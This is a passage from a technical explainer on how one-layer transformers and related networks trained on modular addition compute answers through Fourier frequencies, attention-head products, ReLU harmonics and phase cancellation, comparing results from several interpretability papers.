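The four peaks are at frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. Only frequency 47 gives each residue its own position. The other three share factors with 112, so they place more than one residue at each position. Frequency 2 has 56 positions with two residues at each, frequency 8 has 14 positions, and frequency 56 has only two, which separate the squares modulo 113 from the non-squares. Without frequency 47, every answer c would tie with 113 − c, because their logarithms differ by 56 and the other three waves all repeat over that distance.

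The even frequencies may also explain the cosine bias. A wave of even frequency has the same value at c and 113 − c, so its ordinary transform has no sine components. Three of Nguyen's four frequencies are even, and the networks of Furuta and colleagues would show a cosine bias if they also relied mostly on even frequencies.

Nguyen concludes that the network adds logarithms by the same Fourier method that other networks use for residues. Plots of individual neurons support this. When both inputs are sorted by logarithm, the neurons' activity forms diagonal stripes, as expected if it depends on the sum of the logarithms. The evidence is weaker than for addition because he reports no ablations. He states that follow-up runs gave sparse spectra for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. He also states that about 80% of random seeds at 113 showed the mechanism, but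 he does not describe what the remaining networks do.

Another experiment by Furuta and colleagues fits his account. They took a network trained on addition, froze everything except the embedding and unembedding, and retrained those two matrices on multiplication. With small training sets, the new network generalised sooner than one trained from scratch, and the same happened going from multiplication to addition. We would expect this if both operations share the layers that combine angles and differ only in which angle each residue receives. However, layers frozen after training on subtraction made it hard for a new network to learn even subtraction, so the method is an imperfect test of whether operations share layers.

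## The attention heads: the first products of sines and cosines

The attention layer brings the waves in a and the waves in b together at "=", and it can begin multiplying them, which is step 2 of the algorithm. Each head multiplies a copied vector by an attention weight and adds the result to the residual stream. Both the vector and the weight depend on the inputs, so Nanda and colleagues call the heads a natural place for the multiplication. In the mainline network, however, only two of the four heads compute products that are useful for addition.

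### From attention scores to a sigmoid

A head's score on a position is the dot product of the query from "=" and the key from that position, divided by √32 because the head has 32 dimensions. The query is the same for every question, so the score on the first position depends only on a:

score on a = C[a] + D_0, where C[n] = (W_Q x_2) · (W_K E_n) / √32.

Here W_Q and W_K are the matrices that compute the query and the keys, E_n is the embedding of residue n, and D_0 is a constant from the position vector. C is a lookup table with one number for each residue, written with square brackets to distinguish it from the cosine C_a. The score on the second position is C[b] + D_1, where D_1 is another constant. A head's query and key matrices contain 8,192 weights, but they affect how the head divides its attention between a and b only through the table's 113 numbers and the two constants.

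Balcells found that every head gives the two numbers equal attention on average. That would not happen if D_0 and D_1 differed much, so both can be dropped. Ignoring the tiny attention from "=" to itself, the softmax then has two terms, and the share of attention on a is

A = e^C[a] / (e^C[a] + e^C[b]) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C[a] − C[b])) = σ(C[a] − C[b]).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero. Since σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, swapping a and b swaps the two weights. For example, a head that puts 75% of its attention on 100 in 100 + 20 also puts 75% on 100 in 20 + 100. The weights depend on the numbers and not their positions, which suits addition because order doesn't affect the sum.

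In the trained network each table is close to a single wave:

C[n] ≈ F cos(w_k n) + G sin(w_k n).

Nanda and colleagues fitted F and G for each head, and the fits explained 99.0%, 95.2%, 99.1% and 92.4% of the variance of the four tables. The embedding partly accounts for these close fits, because the dot product of a fixed vector with a point on the embedding's six planes is a sum of six waves, one for each frequency. But the embedding doesn't make one wave so much larger than the others, so the model must have learned query and key weights that select it.

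The sigmoid still stands between the table and the attention weight. Its slope at zero is ¼, and it flattens out on both sides. The differences C[a] − C[b] run from about −5 to 5, and at 5 the sigmoid is 0.993, while a straight line with slope ¼ would have reached 1.75. One might expect a straight line to be a poor substitute over such a range. Yet the best-fitting line,

A ≈ 0.5 + E (C[a] − C[b]),

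explains 97.5% of the variance, with a slope E smaller than ¼. One reason is that large differences are uncommon. If C is a pure wave, about 63% of all pairs have a difference less than half the largest possible one. The network doesn't seem to need the curvature either, since replacing the sigmoid with the line slightly lowers the test loss.

### The pattern of each head

Putting the wave into the linear formula gives

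A ≈ 0.5 + α [cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)] + β [sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b)].

The table lists the coefficients that Nanda and colleagues fitted for each head, along with the frequencies in the vectors that the head copies to "=".

| Head | Frequency of the pattern | α | β | FVE of the formula | Frequencies copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 99.03% | almost only 35 |
| 1 | 42 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 98.49% | all five key frequencies |
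| 2 | 52 | 0.29 | −0.05 | 99.07% | almost only 52 |
| 3 | 42 | −0.26 | 0.04 | 97.91% | all five key frequencies |

For 100 + 20, residue 100 is 2 steps round the circle at frequency 52, and residue 20 is 23 steps round. Their cosines are 0.994 and 0.288 and their sines 0.111 and 0.958, so head 2's attention to 100 is about

0.5 + 0.29 × 0.706 − 0.05 × (−0.847) = 0.75.

The formula is slightly wrong at the extremes. Real weights must stay between 0 and 1, but the formula can give head 2 a weight of about 1.09 on one number and −0.09 on the other. This happens because the strength of head 2's pattern, √(α² + β²), is about 0.29, and two cosines can differ by as much as 2.

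Similar patterns appear in networks that add more than two numbers. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports cosine-shaped attention matrices in a one-layer transformer with 160 heads that adds four numbers modulo 31.

### Multiplying the pattern by what the head copies

Let V_a and V_b be the vectors that a head would add to the stream at "=" if it attended only to a or only to b. Its actual output is

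A V_a + (1 − A) V_b = ½ (V_a + V_b) + (A − ½)(V_a − V_b).

The first term is a plain average of the two vectors, which the head would produce even if its attention never varied. It contains only first-order terms, meaning waves in a alone or b alone at the original frequency. The second term multiplies the pattern by the difference between the copied vectors, which creates the products of sines and cosines.

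Heads 0 and 2 copy almost a single frequency, the same one as in their pattern. For such a head, write w for w_k and

V_n = cos(wn) g + sin(wn) h,

where g and h are fixed vectors of 128 numbers. This leaves out the position vectors, which contribute only constants and first-order terms. Suppose also that the score is a pure cosine, so that β = 0. Head 2 comes close to this. Then A − ½ = α [cos(wa) − cos(wb)], and the second term has a component along h and another along g.

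The component along h comes from the copied sines:

α [cos(wa) − cos(wb)] [sin(wa) − sin(wb)]

= α [½ sin(2wa) + ½ sin(2wb) − sin(w(a+b))].

The expression contains the sine of the sum angle, which the algorithm needs, and two extra waves that each depend on only one input. The minus sign doesn't matter, because a later matrix can reverse it. The extra waves have twice the head's frequency, which is 104 for a head at frequency 52 and 70 for a head at frequency 35. Frequency 104 duplicates 9, and 70 duplicates 43, neither of which is a key frequency.

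The component along g comes from the copied cosines:

α [cos(wa) − cos(wb)]²

= α [1 + ½ cos(2wa) + ½ cos(2wb) − cos(w(a+b)) − cos(w(a−b))].

Here the cosine of the sum angle and the cosine of the difference angle appear in equal amounts. The questions 100 + 20 and 60 + 60 both have the answer 7, but their differences are 80 and 0. If the difference term reached the logits, the scores would vary between questions with the same answer.

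Later layers can't solve this by reading only the direction h, because step 3 of the algorithm needs both the sine and the cosine of the sum angle. Adding a sine component to the score (β ≠ 0) doesn't help, because it changes which direction in the plane of g and h is free of the difference term but still leaves only one such direction. A second head with the same frequency could help if its pattern were a quarter turn out of phase. Subtracting its sine component from the first head's cosine component would cancel cos(w(a−b)) and leave the cosine of the sum angle, plus waves in a or b alone. The mainline network has only one product-forming head for each of the frequencies 35 and 52, so the MLP and the output weights have to separate the sum and difference terms.

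Another way to write the two components shows a further limit:

along h: −α [1 − cos(w(a−b))] sin(w(a+b))

along g: α [1 − cos(w(a−b))] [1 − cos(w(a+b))].

Both contain the factor 1 − cos(w(a−b)), which ranges from 0 to almost 2 depending on how far apart a and b are on the circle. When a = b, the factor is zero and the head produces no varying product, because the two copied vectors are identical and it makes no difference how the head divides its attention between them. For the 113 questions where a = b, such as 60 + 60, the attention layer supplies only first-order terms, so the MLP alone has to get from the angle of a to twice that angle.

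Even on other questions, the products are the smaller part of what these heads add. If the copied points form a circle, as they do in the embedding, a pattern of strength 0.29 puts about a quarter of the output's variance into the second term, and the other three quarters come from the plain average.

### The pair of heads whose patterns cancel

Heads 1 and 3 both have patterns at frequency 42, but with nearly opposite coefficients. Adding the two formulas gives a combined attention to a of

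A_1 + A_3 ≈ 1 + 0.01 [cos(w_42 a) − cos(w_42 b)],

which stays within 2% of 1. If both heads copy the same vectors, their joint output is

(A_1 + A_3) V_a + (2 − A_1 − A_3) V_b ≈ V_a + V_b.

The products cancel, and what remains is the sum of the first-order terms at all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues report that the two heads copy almost exactly the same thing. Their plot compares the sizes of the Fourier components but not their directions, and both must match for the products to cancel fully.

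The cancellation is useful because it removes products of waves with different frequencies. These would be noise, since the sum-angle identities only use products of waves with the same frequency. Either head alone would create such products, for example cos(w_42 a) sin(w_14 b), because its pattern has frequency 42 but it copies waves of all five frequencies. The cancellation also removes the products with both waves at frequency 42, which would have been useful.

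Nanda and colleagues conclude that heads 1 and 3 increase the size of the key frequencies in the residual stream. This slightly understates their role, because the residual stream at "=" contains none of these frequencies before attention. With all the heads removed, the network does worse than guessing. Heads 0 and 2 copy little besides frequencies 35 and 52, so frequencies 14, 41 and 42 reach the MLP almost entirely through heads 1 and 3.

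Nanda and colleagues speculate that the network uses half its heads this way because weight decay keeps the embedding small, and the two heads make up for it by enlarging the signal. This fits how weight decay works, because the penalty grows with the square of the weights. Suppose a signal passes through three single weights and must come out 8 times larger. Weights of 8, 1 and 1 have squares adding up to 66, but three weights of 2 have squares adding up to only 12. Spreading the enlargement over the embedding and the attention matrices therefore gives a smaller penalty than putting it all in the embedding.

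This doesn't explain why the heads have opposite patterns. Two heads that always split their attention evenly would also output V_a + V_b, and they would need no query or key weights. The trained model's query and key weights have survived weight decay, as frequency 31 has in the embedding. This suggests that the cancellation is incomplete in some useful way, or that some other effect on the loss maintains the weights, but the published fits don't show which.

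### The remaining products

The attention layer thus supplies same-frequency products at 35 and 52, and hardly any at 14, 41 and 42. Yet the MLP neurons' activations contain products at all five frequencies. Balcells sorted the neurons by the key frequency that best explains their activations and counted 44 at frequency 14, 145 at 41 and 87 at 42, a total of 276 of the 433 neurons with a clear frequency. The products at 14, 41 and 42 must therefore arise mainly in the MLP, though this is inferred from the heads' patterns, not measured. A direct test would be to take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the neurons' inputs, before ReLU, and look for products at those three frequencies.

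The MLP probably does much of the multiplying at frequencies 35 and 52 too. Those frequencies have 93 and 64 neurons, so getting some products from attention has not obviously reduced the number of neurons they use. The questions with a = b also show that the MLP must be able to compute the products itself at every frequency.

Other networks divide the multiplication differently between attention and the MLP. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a one-layer image generator on addition modulo 23, with the letters A to W standing for the residues. The model receives pictures of two letters and turns a patch of noise into a picture of the letter for their sum. Its attention weights and copied vectors both mainly use frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Kim and colleagues transformed the inputs to the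 MLP neurons and found that the first-order terms had largely disappeared and products dominated, so attention does most of the multiplying in this model, at all four frequencies.

At the other extreme, *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a transformer whose second layer performs modular addition without using varying attention weights. In its analysis, feeding the plain sum of the two copied vectors, the same V_a + V_b that heads 1 and 3 produce together, directly into that layer's MLP gave correct outputs for 99.94% of pairs. Networks with constant attention also learn the task, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes how they average the two embeddings and then double the frequency in the MLP. A network that can vary its attention won't necessarily use it to multiply. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers of width 1,024 with ordinary attention and, after several tries,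 obtained one that met their criteria for this averaging method.

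## The MLP neurons: how ReLU produces the angle of the sum

The MLP, rather than the attention layer, forms most of the products of sines and cosines that the algorithm needs. Each neuron only adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then applies ReLU, so it cannot multiply directly.

### Single-frequency neurons

Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's 12,769 activations with a polynomial of degree 2 in the sines and cosines of one key frequency. The polynomial combines a constant, the four first-order terms C_a, S_a, C_b and S_b, and the four products C_a C_b, C_a S_b, S_a C_b and S_a S_b. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), called the single-frequency neurons, the best fit explains more than 85% of the variance. The other 79 fall below that threshold at every key frequency.

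The output weights follow the same grouping. For the 44 neurons of frequency 14, the columns of W_L consist almost entirely of the sine and cosine of frequency 14, and the same holds for the other groups. The single-frequency neurons therefore form five parallel groups, one for each circle, and the network combines their results only in the logits.

The fits are good enough that substituting the polynomials for the neurons barely changes the loss. But they do not explain how a neuron produces its output, because the polynomial contains the product C_a C_b and nothing in the neuron multiplies C_a by C_b.

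### How ReLU doubles an angle

Take a neuron that responds to one frequency, and write w for w_k. Suppose the attention layer gives a and b equal weight, as heads 1 and 3 do when their outputs are added. The neuron's input weights then pick out one direction in the plane of that frequency, which fixes a phase φ. Leaving out the bias and the overall scale, the neuron receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ).

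This is the standard identity for adding two cosines. It shows that their sum is already a product, but an inconvenient one, because one factor depends on the difference between a and b and the other depends on half the sum angle.

Half the sum angle does not wrap round correctly. The sums 120 and 7 stand for the same residue, but at an odd frequency their half angles differ by half a turn. ReLU removes this discrepancy by doubling the half angle.

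To see how, write θ for w(a+b)/2 + φ. ReLU keeps the positive half of the wave cos θ and flattens the negative half to zero. The result still repeats once per turn, but it has corners, so it is no longer a single wave. Its Fourier series is

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/(3π)) cos 2θ − (2/(15π)) cos 4θ + …

The terms after the constant are harmonics, waves that complete a whole number of cycles per turn. They come from the two parts of ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|. The ½x part is the original wave at half its amplitude. The ½|x| part repeats twice per turn, so it contributes the constant and the even harmonics.

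The neuron's real input is cos θ multiplied by 2q, where q = cos(w(a−b)/2). A positive factor simply scales the output. A negative one also turns the wave upside down, which changes the sign of the first harmonic and leaves the even ones alone. Both cases fit one formula:

ReLU(2q cos θ) = q cos θ + |q| [2/π + (4/(3π)) cos 2θ − (4/(15π)) cos 4θ + …]

Since 2θ = w(a+b) + 2φ, the second harmonic is a cosine of the full sum angle, shifted by twice the neuron's phase.

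This harmonic makes up a small part of the activation. For evenly spread inputs, first-order terms account for about 74% of the variance of such a neuron, the cosine of the sum angle for 11%, the cosine of the difference angle for another 11%, and other waves for the remaining 4%. The polynomial of Nanda and colleagues would therefore explain about 96% of this ideal neuron's variance. We should expect a quadratic to fit a ReLU neuron well when the neuron receives a single frequency, even if most of its activation is irrelevant to the answer.

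### Cancelling the other terms

The output weights have to extract the second harmonic from the rest. Suppose that a neuron with input phase φ adds to the logit of candidate c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). Multiplying this weight by the second harmonic gives

cos(w(a+b) + 2φ) cos(wc + 2φ) = ½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ½ cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ).

The first term is the score the algorithm needs. It doesn't contain φ, so it is the same for every neuron in the group and adds up across them. Every other term keeps some multiple of φ:

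| Part of the activation | Multiples of φ after applying the output weight |
|---|---|
| Constant | 2φ |
| First harmonic | φ and 3φ |
| Second harmonic | none (the score) and 4φ |
| Fourth harmonic | 2φ and 6φ |
| Sixth harmonic | 4φ and 8φ |

If the neurons' phases are spread evenly round the circle, the terms containing φ point in all directions equally and add up to zero. What n such neurons leave behind is

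n × (2/(3π)) × |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

Five evenly spaced phases are enough. With n evenly spaced phases, a term containing mφ cancels unless n divides m. Three phases fail because the 3φ term survives and is more than twice as large as the score. Four fail because doubling them gives only 0 and half a turn, so every output weight is cos(wc) or its negative, and the network cannot distinguish c from 113 − c. With five phases, the lowest surviving multiple is 10φ, which first appears in the weak eighth harmonic.

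The table checks this for 100 + 20 at frequency 14, using five neurons. The input angles are 140.2° and 172.0°, as in the earlier example, and q is 0.962.

| φ | Input | After ReLU | Weight for candidate 7 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.758 | 0 | 0.672 | 0 |
| 72° | −1.284 | 0 | −0.108 | 0 |
| 144° | 0.965 | 0.965 | −0.497 | −0.479 |
| 216° | 1.880 | 1.880 | 0.912 | 1.715 |
| 288° | 0.197 | 0.197 | −0.979 | −0.193 |

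The unrounded contributions add up to 1.0425, and the formula gives 1.0203. The 2% difference comes from the eighth and higher harmonics. Candidate 7 has the highest score, but candidate 112, its neighbour on this circle, is only slightly lower at 1.0423.

With five evenly spaced phases, the peak of the score never moves more than 1.52° from the true sum angle. Neighbouring candidates are 3.19° apart, so the right answer is always the closest one to the peak, though sometimes by a thin margin. Five ReLU neurons at one frequency could therefore answer all 12,769 questions correctly. The mainline network has between 44 and 145 neurons at each key frequency, which leaves much more room for irregular phases.

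### The difference-angle factor

The phases cannot remove the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, because it multiplies every neuron in the group equally. The factor is 1 when a = b and close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. It never reaches zero because P is odd, so no two residues are exactly opposite. The right answer therefore scores highest at each frequency, but the size of its lead depends on a − b.

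Compare 58 + 62 with 100 + 20, which has the same answer. The difference between 58 and 62 is 4, and at frequency 14 that puts them 56 steps apart on a circle of 113. The factors at the five key frequencies are:

| k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 0.731 | 0.152 | 0.042 | 0.877 |

Only frequencies 35 and 52 contribute much, and both happen to give the wrong answer 20, which is off by 13, almost the same score as the correct answer 7. In the ideal algorithm with equal weights, 7 leads 20 by 3.50, but including the factors shrinks the lead to 0.25.

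Zhong and colleagues found the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| in networks with constant attention. They call this version of the computation the Pizza algorithm, to distinguish it from the Clock algorithm, whose scores do not depend on a−b. The two formulas are so similar that a good fit may not show which one a network uses. Over all questions, the plain cosine cos(w(a+b−c)) explains 81% of the variance of the same cosine multiplied by the factor.

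### Neurons as numerical integration

Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Jason Gross published a version of this mechanism in December 2024, in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They argue that earlier work had left the MLP as the last black box in these networks, and that Nanda and colleagues had described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how it turns one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the MLP doubles frequencies, but only by running every input through it. Andrey Gromov had given an explicit formula in 2023 for networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, and then mainly checked that trained weights have roughly one frequency each.

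The criticism seems fair. The 2023 paper's abstract claims to "fully reverse engineer" the learned algorithm. The paper shows that products appear in the neurons and that the output weights use them, but it doesn't derive those products from ReLU. Chan co-wrote both papers.

Yip and colleagues also propose a standard for judging explanations of an MLP. Running all P² questions through the MLP gives its exact behaviour but requires no understanding. They count an explanation as progress if it lets someone bound the outputs for every question with much less computation, ideally in time proportional to the number of weights. Such a bound has to come from the structure of the weights, because it is computed without running most of the inputs.

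Their explanation treats the neurons of one frequency as a way of measuring the area under a curve. Lay the phase φ along an axis from −π to π. Each neuron is then a rectangle. Its phase fixes the point at which it samples the curve, the size of its weights sets the rectangle's width, and its height is the activation multiplied by the cosine in its output weight. Adding up the neurons approximates an integral with an exact value:

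∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The harmonic series gives the same result. The average of the integrand over all phases is cos(w(a+b−c))/(3π), and multiplying by 2π, the length of the phase axis, gives the coefficient ⅔. A negative q flips the sign of the cosine inside ReLU but leaves the integral unchanged.

They tested this on one-layer transformers with four heads, a residual stream of width 128 and 512 ReLU neurons, trained on addition modulo 59. They fixed the attention at ½ on each number, so these networks can't form products before the MLP. The network they studied most closely has key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most neurons, a single frequency explains over 96% of the variance of the input to ReLU and a single frequency explains over 98% of the variance of the output weights. The input and output frequencies almost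 always match, and the output phases are almost exactly twice the input phases. At frequency 12, a straight line relating the two sets of phases explains over 99% of the variance.

The evidence for evenly spread phases is weaker. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Random phases would also have gaps whose standard deviation is close to their average, so the phases cover the whole circle but are hardly regular in their spacing. The sum's error is nevertheless only 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, whereas around 116 equally weighted neurons with random phases would typically be off by about 30%. The irregularity must therefore be mostly local, or the neurons' weights must compensate for it. Either would keep the sum accurate, because cancellation depends on the balance round the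 whole circle and not on any particular gap.

### What the error bounds cover

To bound the error without running the model on the inputs, Yip and colleagues work with the ½|x| part of ReLU, which produces the second harmonic. The curve that the rectangles approximate has a slope of at most 2, so its height at a sampled phase differs from its height at a nearby phase by at most twice the distance between the two phases. Adding up this worst case over all the rectangles bounds the total error, and a second term allows for output phases that are not exactly 2φ. The bound takes time proportional to the number of neurons to compute and holds for all a, b and c.

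| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven upper bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Assuming the integral is always zero would give a relative error of 1, so bounds below 1 carry some information. However, the bounds are more than ten times larger than the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute this looseness to the uneven phases, because an excess of rectangles in one region partly offsets a shortage in the next, and they have no efficient way to account for this in the bounds.

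The bounds apply only to the main part of the MLP's computation at each neuron's main frequency, in a network with constant attention. They leave out the ½x part of ReLU, the neurons' biases and the paths that bypass the MLP, so they do not guarantee that the network answers correctly.

The pattern recurs in many, but not all, of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained with different random seeds. In 100 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, excluding neurons whose largest component was the constant. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons were exceptions. Among the 100, the doubled-phase relation had an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency in 78. Only 54 passed the paper's test for roughly uniform phases, which requires the average gap between phases to exceed the standard deviation of the gaps. Random phases would pass about half the time, so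 the evidence again supports coverage of the circle rather than regular spacing. The 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and the integration errors were below 0.1 at 295 of them (82%).

### Double frequencies compensate for the difference

Constant attention should have produced Pizza logits in Yip and colleagues' main network, but the logits fit better without the Pizza formula's difference-angle factor (R² = 0.98) than with it (R² = 0.86). When the researchers kept only the ½|x| part of ReLU, the fit was better with the factor (0.99) than without it (0.85). So the |x| part produces Pizza logits, and the ½x part makes them look like the Clock's.

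They trace this to a weaker wave in each neuron's input, usually at twice its main frequency. At frequency 12, for example, the second-largest component is at 24, and at frequency 22 it is at 15, which is equivalent to 44 modulo 59. About 84% of the neurons across all the seeds have this pattern. The phase of the extra wave is close to 2φ plus half a turn, so the neuron receives, on a smaller scale,

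−cos(2wa + 2φ) − cos(2wb + 2φ) = −2 cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b) + 2φ).

This wave already has the full sum angle, so ReLU doesn't need to double anything. The ½x part passes it straight through, and the output weights turn it into a multiple of

−cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)).

When a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1, and the extra term supports the right answer where the main term is weakest. When a = b, the extra term works against the right answer, but the main term is strongest.

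The correction changes the overall multiplier of cos(w(a+b−c)) to |q| − r cos(w(a−b)), where r is the relative strength of the extra wave. With r at about 0.42, the plain cosine explains 98.9% of the variance, up from 81% without the correction and close to the 0.98 that Yip and colleagues measured. A network can therefore have nearly Clock-like logits while its neurons mostly use the Pizza method.

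### Two-layer networks without attention

A February 2026 paper by He and colleagues describes a similar mechanism in a two-layer network for addition modulo 23, which has no attention and no biases. Each neuron adds one weight for the value of a and one for the value of b, then applies ReLU, so its input has exactly the form the derivation assumes. They trained the network on all 529 pairs, with no test set, because that gave cleaner weights.

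Each neuron's input weights follow a cosine of a single frequency almost perfectly across the 23 residues, and so do its output weights. For all 512 neurons, the output phase is twice the input phase φ. Within each group of neurons that share a frequency, the averages of the cosine and sine of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ are all close to zero. These averages test cancellation more directly than the spacing of the phases does, because the largest unwanted terms contain these multiples of φ. The neurons' weights also have similar sizes, so no neuron dominates the sum.

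The network tolerates a surprising change. He and colleagues replaced ReLU with other functions after training, without adjusting any weights:

| Function | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| \|x\| | 100% | 0.000 |
| x² | 100% | 0.000 |
| x⁴ | 100% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| eˣ | 100% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| x | 4.1% | 4.246 |
| x³ | 3.6% | 3.891 |

Random guessing gives 4.3% accuracy. The functions that fail are odd, meaning that negating the input negates the output. Odd functions of cos θ contain only odd harmonics, so they can't produce the second harmonic, whereas the other functions all have an even part that can. The experiment is stronger evidence for the harmonic account than a fit would be, because it changes the network and the account predicts which changes make it fail.

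It also shows that this network relies less on the ½x part of ReLU than the one Yip and colleagues studied. A likely reason is that this network uses all 11 frequencies. When a and b are nearly opposite at one frequency, they are far from opposite at others, so there is less need for a correction at double frequencies.

### The flawed indicator

For their theorem, He and colleagues replace ReLU with squaring, which produces only a constant and a second harmonic. With an output phase of 2φ, one neuron's contribution to candidate c is proportional to

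cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)].

The last two terms are noise that depends on the neuron's phase. The first of these is twice as large as the signal, so a single neuron does not reliably indicate the answer. He et al. describe the neurons' combined effect as majority voting, though the contributions are added rather than counted.

The theorem assumes full diversification, which consists of three conditions. Every frequency from 1 to (P−1)/2 has the same number of neurons, N. Every neuron has the same strength s, which is the square of its input amplitude times its output amplitude. Within each frequency group, the cosines and sines of 2φ add up to zero, and so do those of 4φ. This phase condition is weaker than even spacing, but it still removes both noise terms exactly.

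The difference-angle factor remains, now squared. Adding up all the frequencies turns the cosines into isolated peaks:

logit(c) = (sN/2) × [−1 + (P/2) × (1 if c = a+b) + (P/4) × (1 if c = 2a) + (P/4) × (1 if c = 2b)],

where all the equalities are modulo P. An indicator function is 1 at one chosen value and 0 elsewhere. This one is flawed because it has extra peaks at 2a and 2b, the spikes that the difference-angle factor was already shown to cause.

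In their online walk-through, He and colleagues work out 3 + 7 modulo 23. In units of sN/2, the right answer, 10, has a logit of 10.5. The wrong answers 6 and 14, which are twice 3 and twice 7, have 4.75, and every other candidate has −1. The right answer leads by at least 5.75 units. This gap grows with s, so large enough weights bring the probability of the right answer as close to 1 as required. If a = b, the three peaks coincide, so for 5 + 5 the answer 10 gets 22 units and there is no false peak.

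With squaring, the false peaks are half as high as the true one, measured from the background. With ReLU, the factor is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and the same calculation makes the false peaks a third as high and adds small dips at 3a−b and 3b−a. He et al. found that, for a fixed number of neurons, full diversification gives a larger gap than using fewer frequencies or uneven phases. Their analysis of training also derives the doubled phases and explains how one frequency comes to dominate each neuron.

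### Which results apply to the mainline network

The expansion of ReLU into harmonics holds in any network, but the neurons must also receive suitable inputs. The mainline neurons at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 probably do. Almost all of the signal at these frequencies comes from heads 1 and 3, whose combined output weights a and b equally. The 276 neurons in these three frequency groups should therefore receive two cosines with a common phase, plus a constant from the bias and the "=" token.

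The cancellation still works with the constant included. In an appendix, Yip and colleagues show that the argument holds for any response that depends on wa + φ and wb + φ and stays the same when a and b are swapped or when both angles change sign. With evenly spread phases and doubled output phases, the result is cos(w(a+b−c)) multiplied by a number that depends only on a−b. A bias can change that number, but it doesn't move the peak as long as the number stays positive.

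The 157 neurons at frequencies 35 and 52 need a longer derivation because they also receive the products from heads 0 and 2. Those heads' attention patterns have their own fixed phases, so the neurons' inputs no longer depend only on wa + φ and wb + φ. The products might help with the difference-angle factor, because their strength is proportional to 1 − cos(w(a−b)), which is largest when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, where ReLU's own contribution is weakest.

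The flawed-indicator theorem does not apply to the mainline network, which uses only five of the 56 available frequencies, too few for the cosines to add up to isolated peaks. The cancellation within each frequency group could still occur, because it does not depend on the number of frequencies. Neither Yip and colleagues nor He and colleagues analysed the mainline network, so their papers do not establish whether its neurons have doubled and balanced phases, and the error bounds do not extend to it. A first test would need only the phase of each neuron's input and the phase of its column in W_L.

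Nanda and colleagues found that, for each key frequency, a plain sine or cosine of the sum angle explains over 90% of the variance in the combinations of neurons read by W_L. An uncorrected difference-angle factor would limit this to 81%, so something in the mainline network must reduce the factor's effect.

Double frequencies are one candidate, and they may explain why the embedding contains a sixth frequency, 31. Twice 41 is 82, and frequency 82 is equivalent to frequency 31 modulo 113. A correcting wave would appear in the embedding but not in W_L, as frequency 31 does, because the neurons of frequency 41 would take it as input and produce output at frequency 41. Heads 0 and 2 also create waves at twice their own frequencies, which could provide the same correction for 35 and 52. The embedding has no matching peaks for frequencies 14 and 42, whose doubles are 28 and 29, so double frequencies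 would be at most part of the explanation. The match between 31 and twice 41 could also be a coincidence. Measuring how strongly the 145 neurons of frequency 41 respond to frequency 31, and with what phase, would show whether they use it as a correction.

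## The output weights and the logits

The model's last operation multiplies the neuron activations by the neuron-logit map W_L to produce the logits. This matrix has to carry out steps 3 and 4 of the algorithm, which it can do exactly if the neurons supply the sum angle.

### Ten directions in W_L

Nanda and colleagues take the Fourier transform down each column of W_L, treating the candidate c as they treated the residue a in the embedding. With W_L[c] for the row of candidate c, this gives two vectors for each frequency:

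u_k = (2/P) Σ_c cos(w_k c) W_L[c]

v_k = (2/P) Σ_c sin(w_k c) W_L[c]

Both have 512 entries, one for each neuron. An entry of u_k measures how strongly that neuron adds the wave cos(w_k c) to the logits, and v_k does the same for the sine. All 56 frequencies together with the average row would rebuild W_L exactly. Keeping only the five key frequencies gives

W_L[c] ≈ Σ_k [cos(w_k c) u_k + sin(w_k c) v_k], for k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52.

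The norm of the remainder is under 0.55% of the norm of W_L, so the ten waves miss only about 0.003% of the matrix's squared norm. For a random matrix of this shape, any ten waves would capture only about 9% of the squared norm. The approximation is this close even though it leaves out the average row, which adds the same amount to every candidate's logit. This uniform shift doesn't affect the softmax, so weight decay can remove it without changing the model's predictions.

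Each group of neurons writes only its own frequency, so the 44 neurons of frequency 14 have sizeable entries only in u_14 and v_14, and vectors of different frequencies barely overlap. A neuron's two entries set the size and phase of the wave it writes across the candidates. The remainder also includes the 79 neurons that fit no single frequency, so they too must write these ten waves or have very small output weights.

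### The sum angle in the neurons

Putting the decomposition into Logits ≈ W_L MLP(a, b) gives

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k [cos(w_k c) (u_k · MLP(a, b)) + sin(w_k c) (v_k · MLP(a, b))].

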